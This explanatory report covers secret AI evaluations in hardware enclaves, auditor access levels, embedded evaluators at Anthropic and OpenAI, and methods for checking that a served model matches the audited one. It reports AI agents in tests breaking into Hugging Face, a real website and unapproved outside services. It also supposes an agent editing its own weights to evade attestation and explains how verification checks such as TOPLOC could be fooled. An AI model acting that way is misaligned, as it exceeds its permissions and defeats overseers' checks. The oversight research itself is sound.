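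### The cost on current chips

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same models with and without enclave protection on one machine with eight B200 chips, and found that a well-configured system lost only 1–3% of its speed. This is far less than the overhead the Cambridge researchers expected from enclaves with GPUs, which was fivefold at best.

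| Work | Chips | Speed lost to the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from an 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Answers from a 72-billion-weight model, improved software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| Answers from a 229-billion-weight model, improved software | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training models of 41–43 billion weights | 8 | 10–13% |

The large loss in the first row comes from the software. The chips calculate as fast as before, but an enclave has to encrypt everything that passes between them. Each command that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so

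extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 commands for each step of its answers, and the delays from these commands added up to 2.2 milliseconds. Each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, about 50% longer. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while each new token is copied back to the main processor. Asad and Grunseid largely removed that wait by copying in the background.

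Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up, because the chips have to encrypt it however well the software is written. This is why training, in which GPUs constantly exchange data, loses more than 10% of its speed. The encryption also slows short replies more than long ones. With the 229-billion-weight model on eight chips, the loss was 14% for 256-token replies and about 1% for 2,048-token replies.

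An evaluator can tolerate even the worst of these slowdowns. A test that takes ten hours without an enclave would take 15 or 16 hours in an enclave with standard software, and less than 10 hours and 20 minutes with a well-configured system. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, and assumed that the enclave was secure. Both work for Confidential.ai, but Nvidia has also reported low overheads.

Microsoft's Azure already offers a language-model service that runs in an enclave, and it publishes a list of the approved models, software and system prompts, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

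### Larger models and agents

The largest model that Asad and Grunseid ran has 397 billion weights, but their machine could in principle hold one with a trillion. Its eight GPUs have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1,460 in total, and a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each. At 16 bits, they would take up 2,000 gigabytes and need at least two machines. Running in an enclave slows the transfer of data to the GPUs from 51.6 gigabytes a second to 3.5, but a terabyte would still load in about five minutes.

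Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of enclaves, and name this as their next step. This will be harder than adding more machines, because Nvidia's enclave mode stops network cards from writing data straight into a GPU's memory, as they normally can. All data must instead go through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows communication. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between GPUs could also leak information about the model. A new hardware standard should eventually allow direct transfers inside the protected area, but the tested chips don't yet support it.

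A question-and-answer test needs no outside connections, so the enclave's software can block them all, but an agent test may need a web browser, files and other computers for the agent to work on. Simulated versions of these could run inside the enclave and keep the test secret, though both sides would have far more code to review. The long transcripts that agents tend to produce should not make speed an obstacle, since Asad and Grunseid found no measurable slowdown in one test with inputs of about 32,000 tokens.

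An enclave also doesn't contain a model by itself, since whether an agent can get out depends on the software inside and the network settings. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of hacking ability, because if a model altered its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the attestation they describe records each layer of software as it loads, and they acknowledge that someone with remote access could change the code after the hash was sent. A skilled agent might do the same, so the enclave would have to keep checking its software throughout the test to detect such changes.

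Even a perfectly secret test may not reliably predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that a system of several agents has many more sources of variation than a single model. Hiding the questions prevents a developer from training for the test, but does not reduce this variation.

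A secret question-and-answer test is practical now for any model that fits on one machine. Agent tests in a small simulated environment look feasible, though neither pilot tried one. For models that need several machines, the cost and the risk of leaks are still unknown.

### Whom do the two sides have to trust?

The main objection to enclaves is that they replace trust in the developer with trust in other companies. In theory, the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to read what is inside. Attestations also prove nothing if the manufacturer loses control of its keys.

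Nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect the lowest layer of the chip's software. Trask and colleagues reply that this layer is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use it to target a particular victim. That helps against a dishonest cloud company, but a flaw in the layer would expose everyone who relies on the chip.

In Google's pilot, the evaluators also had to trust the company whose model they were testing.

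| Part of the system | Who supplied it | What the evaluators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor and GPU | Intel and Nvidia | Signatures from genuine chips, but not the lowest layer of software |
| Enclave operating system | Google | Published source code and hashes; outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy |
| Signing and checking of attestations | Google | Little, because Google's own services did both |
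| Code that runs Gemini | Google | Only part of it |

The operating system's builds depend on private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the published code gets a different hash. Gemini runs on proprietary functions that Google found too difficult to replace with open ones for the pilot, so the method for blacked-out code was only partly usable, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

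Google's control over attestation seems the most serious of these limits. Google could in principle certify an ordinary machine as an enclave and read the questions that evaluators sent to it. Isaac and colleagues state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but that is true only if Google runs its attestation services honestly. Google had little reason to cheat, since being caught would have harmed it far more than seeing the questions would have helped it. The pilot was clearly better than a contract at preventing accidental leaks, which are a large part of the problem, but a regulator investigating a company that it suspects of fraud should ask for stronger protection.

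A regulator could start by having a third party host the test. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud and attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which owned the model or the questions. According to the pilot's report, anyone could run the attestation service, so a regulator could run it or choose a body that both sides trust.

A different host might still break into the enclave, because whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the machine, and researchers have used such access to break enclave protections. The two sides could put the machine in a guarded room with cameras and seals that both check, similar to the jointly inspected clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for replay. The guards would deal with physical tampering, and the enclave would deal with snooping through software. This would be expensive for a single test, but an agency that tests many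 models could use the same room for all of them.

Another option is to use chips from several manufacturers. *Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on different types of enclave, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised (an invented figure). The chance that all three are compromised, so that an attacker could fake the same result on each, is

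0.05³ = 0.000125,

or about 1 in 8,000. But the weights are in all three, and the chance that at least one leaks them is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

almost three times the risk with one enclave. Several manufacturers are therefore a good choice if the regulator mainly fears a faked score, and a bad one if the developer mainly fears theft.

The verifier can also refuse chips with known flaws. An attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, which the chip can't misreport, so each side can set a minimum version and withhold its data from chips running older versions. When researchers discover a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, everyone can raise the minimum, but this doesn't protect tests that have already run.

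A late fix is worse for the developer than for the evaluator, because the evaluator can replace leaked questions, at some expense, but the developer can't get leaked weights back. In Google's pilot, the weights never left Google's own cloud, so the evaluators took most of the new risk. Other developers may insist on the same arrangement. A regulator could accept it for routine tests if an independent body checked the attestations, and keep the guarded room for when it suspects deception.

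## How can auditors get deeper access without weakening a developer's security?

A developer can let auditors study a model's internal workings without giving them a copy by running the auditors' code on its own machines and limiting what comes out. Auditors who also need documents and conversations with staff have to work inside the company, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this in late 2026. Both companies still decide how much these auditors see and can remove confidential evidence from the published reports.

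### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers all of them, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as its source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor with full white-box access may still have no information about the training data.

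| Access | What the auditor can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Measure abilities and look for harmful replies | Little beyond what any customer could learn |
| Activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) and weights | Study how the model reaches an answer; search efficiently for inputs that make it fail | Theft of the weights or the design |
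| Fine-tuning | Check whether a little training brings out hidden dangerous abilities | A more dangerous copy of the model |
| Documents, logs and staff | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision | Leaks of methods and personal data |

### Why answers alone are not enough

A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Suppose a developer's model has a backdoor that activates when a user types three particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-word sequences, and a million test questions of 100 words each would contain about 100 million, less than a millionth of them. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards bad behaviour and use this to guide the search, though even this doesn't guarantee finding every backdoor.

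Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor also can't examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

Sometimes a model's training data explains its answer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. This is less impressive than it looks, because the web has a collection of animals drawn in TikZ that may have been in its training data.

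Deeper access can also reduce the number of queries a test needs. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an auditor who sees only its answers has to ask the question about 900 times to measure that rate to within three percentage points, while one who sees the probability the model gives to each option needs to ask only once.

The timing of access also matters. Outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before release. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack, which it traces to a much earlier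 stage of development.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box tests as the minimum for any audit because they work on every kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

### The developers' case for limits

Bucknall and colleagues write that developers want to hide the architecture, the training methods and the details of the safeguards, as well as the weights and users' personal data. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker get around them. Developers may even withhold the probabilities in the example above, because outsiders can use them to work out parts of the architecture.

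Some of the other motives on the list deserve less sympathy, because a regulator has good reason to protect trade secrets and personal data but none to help a company avoid liability. Keeping training data secret can protect a developer from copyright claims, and being vague about model versions lets it show auditors one model and sell another.

Evaluators have secrets to protect too. Bucknall and colleagues call it a *mutual privacy problem* when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. They find that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's secrets.

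### Sending the code to the model

An auditor who wants to study the weights doesn't need to own a copy. With what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box* access, the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. By their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, apart from taking the weights away. An audit could run like this:

1. The auditor writes and tests the code on a dummy model, as in the double-blind trials.
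2. The auditor sends the code, with a list of the results that should come out.
3. The developer checks the code and runs it on the real model, on a machine with no outside connection.
4. The code reads activations or fine-tunes a temporary copy, then deletes the copy.
5. A separate program checks that the results have the agreed size and format, and releases them.

Because the developer controls the machine, it could run the auditor's code on a better-behaved model than the one being audited. It can also learn from the auditor's code what the auditor is looking for. A secure enclave can address both problems if the model fits inside it.

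Reviewing each experiment also slows an audit down. An auditor investigating a strange behaviour rarely knows at the start which experiments to run, and 100 experiments in a row would take more than three months if each needed a day for approval. The developer and auditor could approve some operations in advance, such as fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples and reporting the score, which the auditor could then combine freely.

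### Five things to settle before sharing

Privacy researchers use a framework called structured transparency to divide an exchange of sensitive information into five elements, which helps the auditor and developer check whether they have forgotten anything. For example, an auditor might want to know how many of its 1,000 secret questions appear in a developer's training data.

- *Input privacy*: neither side sees what the other puts in. A program in an enclave compares the questions with the data.
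- *Output privacy*: the result doesn't give away the inputs. The program releases only the number of matches, and it refuses very short lists of questions, which would let the auditor look up single documents.
- *Input verification*: each side can check that the other's input is genuine. The developer committed to its data before training, and the program compares the data with that commitment.
- *Output verification*: both sides can check that the agreed program produced the result. The enclave's attestation provides the evidence.
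- *Flow governance*: both sides agree on who may run which program and who receives the results, and neither can change these rules alone.

People have to negotiate the rules of flow governance before software can enforce them. Most disputes over outside access in 2026 were about these rules.

### How much can leak through the results?

Suppose an auditor's program sets a model 1,000 tasks and releases a score from 0 to 100 for each. Seven bits are enough for one score, since 2⁷ = 128, so the release contains

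1,000 × 7 = 7,000 bits.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, contain

(4.05 × 10¹¹) × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits.

Even if a dishonest auditor encoded part of the model's weights in every score, it would need more than 900 million audits of this size to extract all of them.

A small secret would easily fit in 7,000 bits, though. They can hold 875 characters at eight bits each, or roughly 140 words, which is enough to outline a new training method. They could also hold 27 256-bit encryption keys. To reduce the risk, the developer can insist that the program report only the average score, rounded to a whole number, which takes seven bits in total. If the auditor needs all 1,000 scores, sorting them into ten bands cuts the release to about 3,300 bits. Small releases add up over many audits, so the limit should cover the whole series.

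Raw activations are too large for this kind of protection. For every token, each of the 126 layers in Llama 3.1 405B passes on 16,384 numbers, which at 16 bits each adds up to about 33 million bits per token. The activations for about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, therefore take up as much space as the weights. An auditor might not be able to rebuild the weights from that much data, but its size alone would no longer rule this out. It is safer to analyse activations on the developer's machines and release only the findings.

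### Letting people in

When auditors read design documents or talk to engineers, developers rely on controls over people and places, because an output limit can't stop auditors from remembering what they learn.

Auditors can examine sensitive material in a supervised room at the developer's site, using the developer's computers, which have no route to outside storage. A guard can keep phones out. The developer can also vet the auditors beforehand for security risks and conflicts of interest. It could use vetting to exclude critics, so it should have to give a reason for each refusal, and the auditor should be free to publish how many people it refused. Narrow permissions limit the harm that one careless or dishonest person can do. For example, an auditor studying a training run may need its logs and saved weights but not the developer's customer records.

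An access log records who opened which file and when. To make tampering evident, the system can chain the entries together:

L(n) = H(L(n − 1), entry n),

where L(n) is the value after n entries and H is a hash function. If both sides sign the latest value every evening, neither can later delete an entry without breaking the chain. After a leak, the log helps the developer find the source and helps an innocent auditor show which files they never opened.

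However, a developer that can read the log can also see what the auditors suspect. For this reason, the European Commission can order providers to switch off logging. A less drastic solution would be to encrypt the entries and give the key to a third party, which would decrypt them only if there was evidence of a leak.

### What government testers received

As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. By September 2025, government testers had much deeper access. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the American and British government institutes pre-release versions of its safeguards, models with and without protection, and internal documents on known weaknesses. The testers could also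 see the scores its filters gave each message, which showed how close an attack had come to succeeding. They got around the safeguards in a way that led Anthropic to redesign them instead of patching the one flaw.

Anthropic concludes that deeper access leads to better findings. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same tests with less access for comparison. The British institute confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it non-public tools and safeguard details.

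Private evaluators also began to get deeper access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Six days at OpenAI

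After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the agents' records at OpenAI. They first had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That gave them at most 18 person-days, far too little to read everything. They wrote in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment was much worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that these AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

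An auditor needs enough time and staff to use the records it receives. AI agents will probably have to do some of the reading, since other AI agents produce the records faster than people can read them. If the auditor's agents run on the developer's own models, the auditor is relying partly on the systems it is investigating. It can reduce this problem by using another company's model inside the secure room and having people check a random sample of that model's work.

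### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

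OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two projects. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

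| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal systems | Selected models, saved training versions, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrecy or technical reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to add |
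| Limits on publication | Redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The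 assessors' own descriptions support this conclusion. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

Unclear rules about contact with evaluators can also put employees at risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A written list of what staff may tell an assessor would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

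### Evidence that readers cannot see

On 5 November, METR published its first results from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

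Readers now have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone. A regulator could ask for the complete report in confidence. Transluce is already due to give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though that committee is part of the organisation under review. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full report, so that any later change could be detected.

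Such trust depends on the evaluator's independence, but the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it uses computing power that OpenAI pays for.

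### Securing the evaluator's side

Evaluators who measure a model's most dangerous abilities often need a version with its safeguards switched off. If their test environment fails, that version can do real damage, as two incidents in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes both.

Irregular, the security company that studied weight theft with RAND, was testing AI models in hacking exercises against fictional targets. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular paused the tests and has found no effects beyond that site's data.

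The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could work under realistic conditions. It named the simulated networks they were allowed to attack but didn't specify how they could use the open internet. Models from OpenAI and another company then used real outside accounts and services in ways the institute had not approved. The institute counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. Staff noticed on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

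Irregular could have caught its error by trying to reach the internet from inside the test before starting the model. It could also have given its targets names that can't exist online, since internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" for this purpose. The institute responded quickly once it noticed the problem, so earlier detection would have helped it most. An evaluator that needs internet access can allow a short list of sites and block the rest, which is safer than relying on a model to follow instructions. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests, and how evaluators should monitor and stop those tests.

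Outside attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) says the attempt failed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treats both as near-misses and has increased its security spending. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator for proof of good security before sharing anything that has to leave the developer's premises.

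## How can anyone tell that the model in use is the one that was audited?

If a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable chips can check a company's answers by rerunning it. Otherwise, outsiders have to trust the company's claim that customers get the audited version. Secure enclaves seem to be the quickest way to change this because the hardware is already on sale, but in mid-2026 the leading developers did not yet offer customers models that run in enclaves.

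### How an audit goes out of date

An audit describes a system as it was during the test, but a company can change the system afterwards without changing the product's name. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists four changes that companies make when they run models for customers, often to save money. They may store the model's numbers less precisely, compress the intermediate results that it keeps while writing an answer, replace the weights with a smaller version, or change the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message.

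Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely next token. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the software that runs the model, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed it. The paper also cites a comparison of companies that host Kimi K2, a model with public weights. Some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called outside tools.

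A company may also switch models on purpose for an audit, which Anchuri and colleagues call "fairwashing" when it hides a biased model.

### What counts as the same system

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. If both products load the same weights file, a regulator that had audited Fable and later checked only the file's hash couldn't tell whether customers were using Fable or Mythos. The difference matters because the safeguards affect how much help a user can get with something dangerous.

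To identify the product, the developer would have to commit to everything that shapes an answer. It could draw up a manifest, a list with a separate hash for each of these parts:

- the weights, in the number format that customers get
- the software that runs the model, with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are
- the system prompt
- the filters on questions and answers, with their thresholds
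- the tools that the model may use, and its permissions

The developer would then publish the Merkle root of the list. Fable and Mythos could have the same entry for the weights, but their roots would differ because their safeguards differ.

A complete manifest changes often. A developer that adjusts a filter every week to block new attacks will publish a new root every week, and the root doesn't show whether the change was trivial. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance which changes need a new test. It might accept a notice for a stricter filter, require a short test for a new number format, and require a new audit for new weights. The short test is useful because compression alone lowered a model's score in the Cambridge enclave trial.

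Two honest companies can also run the same weights and get different behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues ran the 30-billion-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B on two widely used software packages and found that the answers differed about as much as if the model's intermediate results had been compressed in one of them. They leave it to the user to decide whether such a difference matters. A regulator would have to name one implementation as the reference and say how far others may differ from it.

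### Signing every answer

In a double-blind test, an enclave signs a statement about which model earned a score. Attested serving extends this to every answer that customers receive. With the manifest above, it could run like this:

1. The auditor signs the manifest's root after the audit, and the developer enters it in a public transparency log.
2. An enclave on the developer's server loads the model, filters and system prompt, and hashes them.
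3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the resulting root and a new public key.
4. The user's app checks the signature and looks for the root in the log. If it finds the root, it encrypts the question so that only this enclave can read it. If not, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave returns the answer with a signature.

To tie the signature in the last step to a particular answer, the enclave can sign four values together:

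s = Sign(root, H(question), H(answer), n),

where H is a hash function and n is a random number that the user's app has just chosen. If the company changed one word of the answer, the signature would no longer be valid. It couldn't reuse an old signature either, because n would be wrong.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has run since 2024, has a similar design. It handles AI requests too demanding for the user's Apple device. The device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it and compare it with the log. This makes it hard to secretly give one user a special version. However, Apple designed the log to protect privacy, and an entry doesn't mean that an outside auditor has tested the model.

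A company that compresses or fine-tunes a model after the audit needs evidence that the new version came from the audited one. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for producing this kind of evidence, called property attestation. An enclave performs an operation, such as compressing a model, and signs a statement that covers the input, the operation and the result. A regulator could follow a chain of these statements from the audited weights to the ones in use without having been present at any step.

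The system runs on Intel processors and Nvidia H100s and also covers fine-tuning, evaluations and chat sessions. Fine-tuning data may be too large for the enclave's memory, so the program hashes each record as it is read and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't affect the result. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaks through side channels, such as the timing of a computation.

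Attested serving can expose a change to any part of the manifest, even if the change affects only one answer, as long as the user's app checks the signature. It cannot detect what happens outside the enclave. For example, if the filters run on a separate machine, the company could turn them off and the model's signature would still be valid.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. Neither Google's interface for Gemini nor Amazon's Bedrock service offered enclave-protected answers, although Google sold enclaves to cloud customers. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. Ansari expects that providers could offer enclave-protected answers within two to three years, and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. That seems right for models that fit on one machine, but slow traffic between enclaves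 is still a technical obstacle for larger ones.

### Replaying a sample of answers

A verifier that has the weights can check answers without an enclave by running the declared model on the same text. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this takes three to five times less computing than generating the answer did, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

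As with training, rounding prevents the verifier from demanding an exact match. In one cited test, a model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different answers when given the same question 1,000 times with random word choice switched off.

Normally a model chooses each token partly at random. It gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can generate the same ones. Suppose "blue" scores 5.0 and "grey" 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.7. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, and the verifier expects "grey". Karvonen and colleagues then calculate

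gap = highest total − total of the token in the company's answer.

The gap is 0 if the company's answer has "grey" and 0.2 if it has "blue", a difference that could be due to rounding. If the answer has "green", with a total of 1.2, the gap is 4.1, and several gaps of that size would suggest a different model or a fault. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

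In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compressed intermediate results usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version could not reliably detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. Using the same chips and software on both sides solved this.

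A simpler check needs no seed. The verifier measures how likely the company's text is, on average, under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues reduced detection almost to chance by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until this average matched the declared model's.

TOPLOC compares numbers inside the model instead of words. Every 32 tokens, the company saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, packed into 258 bytes. It saves the largest because rounding affects them less than small ones. The verifier recomputes these numbers and counts how many differ in rough size. Honest runs on various chips and software differed in at most 28 of the 128, and Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. A short system prompt telling the model always to praise tacos produced at least 67 differences, and a different model produced at least 125. The method detected every substitution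 they tried, with no false alarms. But they warn that small edits to a prompt and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect.

A dishonest company could get around TOPLOC by having a cheaper model write the answer, then running the declared model over the finished text to produce the numbers TOPLOC checks. The shared seed makes this difficult because the words must also match the declared model's output. Many companies legitimately use a small model to draft text that a large one then checks, and neither team has tested its method on this practice.

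If the company chooses which answers to replay, it can pick ones that the audited model produced. A regulator could instead send questions through ordinary customer accounts, or make the company commit to each day's answers and then choose some at random to replay. Questions that look like a test are no use, because the company can run the audited model just for those. Karvonen and colleagues note that a company could run the full model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero, the easiest setting to check, and use a cheaper model for everyone else. Averaging over many answers also hides rare cheating, so a company that replaces the model for only a few users will probably escape detection.

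The developer of a closed model can replay its own answers, which would have helped Anthropic find its bug. To do the same, a regulator would need access to the weights, perhaps in an enclave or on a cluster that it and the developer have both inspected.

### Opening a random path through the computation

The lightweight proofs that Anchuri and colleagues published in March 2026 let someone without a copy of the model check an answer. Each number that a model computes is a weighted combination of numbers in the layer before, and the check follows one path backwards:

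1. The company publishes a commitment to the audited model's weights.
2. It answers a question and commits to every number that the model computed on the way.
3. The verifier picks one number in the output at random. The company reveals it, the numbers that fed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier checks these against the commitments and repeats the calculation.
5. It then picks one of the numbers that fed in, and continues like this until it reaches the question itself.

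A full path always includes the late layers, where the differences between similar models are larger, and always ends at the real question. Checking single numbers at random would be simpler but less reliable, because two similar models often compute almost the same numbers in their early layers.

They compared the costs on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights.

| | Lightweight proof | Full proof with zkLLM |
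|---|---|---|
| Company's work | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus a tiny amount for each opening | 388 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Verifier's work | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

The lightweight proof saves less time when compared with newer provers. At FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second, proving the 64 tokens in this comparison would take about 0.6 seconds, although that rate is for a faster chip and a different model. FlashProve also hides the weights, while each lightweight proof reveals some of them to the verifier. Judging by the size of the proofs, a few thousand would reveal as many weights as the model contains, though some would be repeats. The lightweight method therefore suits models with public weights, unless Anchuri and colleagues find a way to hide the weights it reveals without much extra computation.

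The scheme's security rests on an assumption called trace separation, which holds that if two models give clearly different answers, their internal numbers also differ enough for a check of a random path to reveal it. Tests on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5% on average, found measurable differences in the internal numbers every time, but used only 25 pieces of text. In attempts to forge a set of numbers that would fit the committed weights, none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

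The assumption does not cover a company that runs the right model and then tampers with the result. If the company changes one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that number. The verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change, and the proofs, at 3.4 megabytes each, would total about 42 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem. The verifier also has to allow for rounding, and Jin and colleagues found with replay that this allowance can hide harmful changes.

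Even if each check has a low chance of detecting a replaced model, repeated checks can still deter a company from routinely replacing the audited one. If each check had a 5% chance of detecting the replacement (an invented figure), 100 independent checks would have a 99.4% chance of detecting it at least once.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a check that uses two companies running the same model. If their answers differ, a referee compares their records at the halfway point, then keeps halving the part where they disagree until one small calculation is left. The referee then repeats that calculation itself. This works if at least one of the two companies is honest. A computation with a billion steps takes only about 30 rounds.

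### Which changes each method would catch

| Change after the audit | Attested serving | Replay | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | Yes | Yes | Yes, in tests so far |
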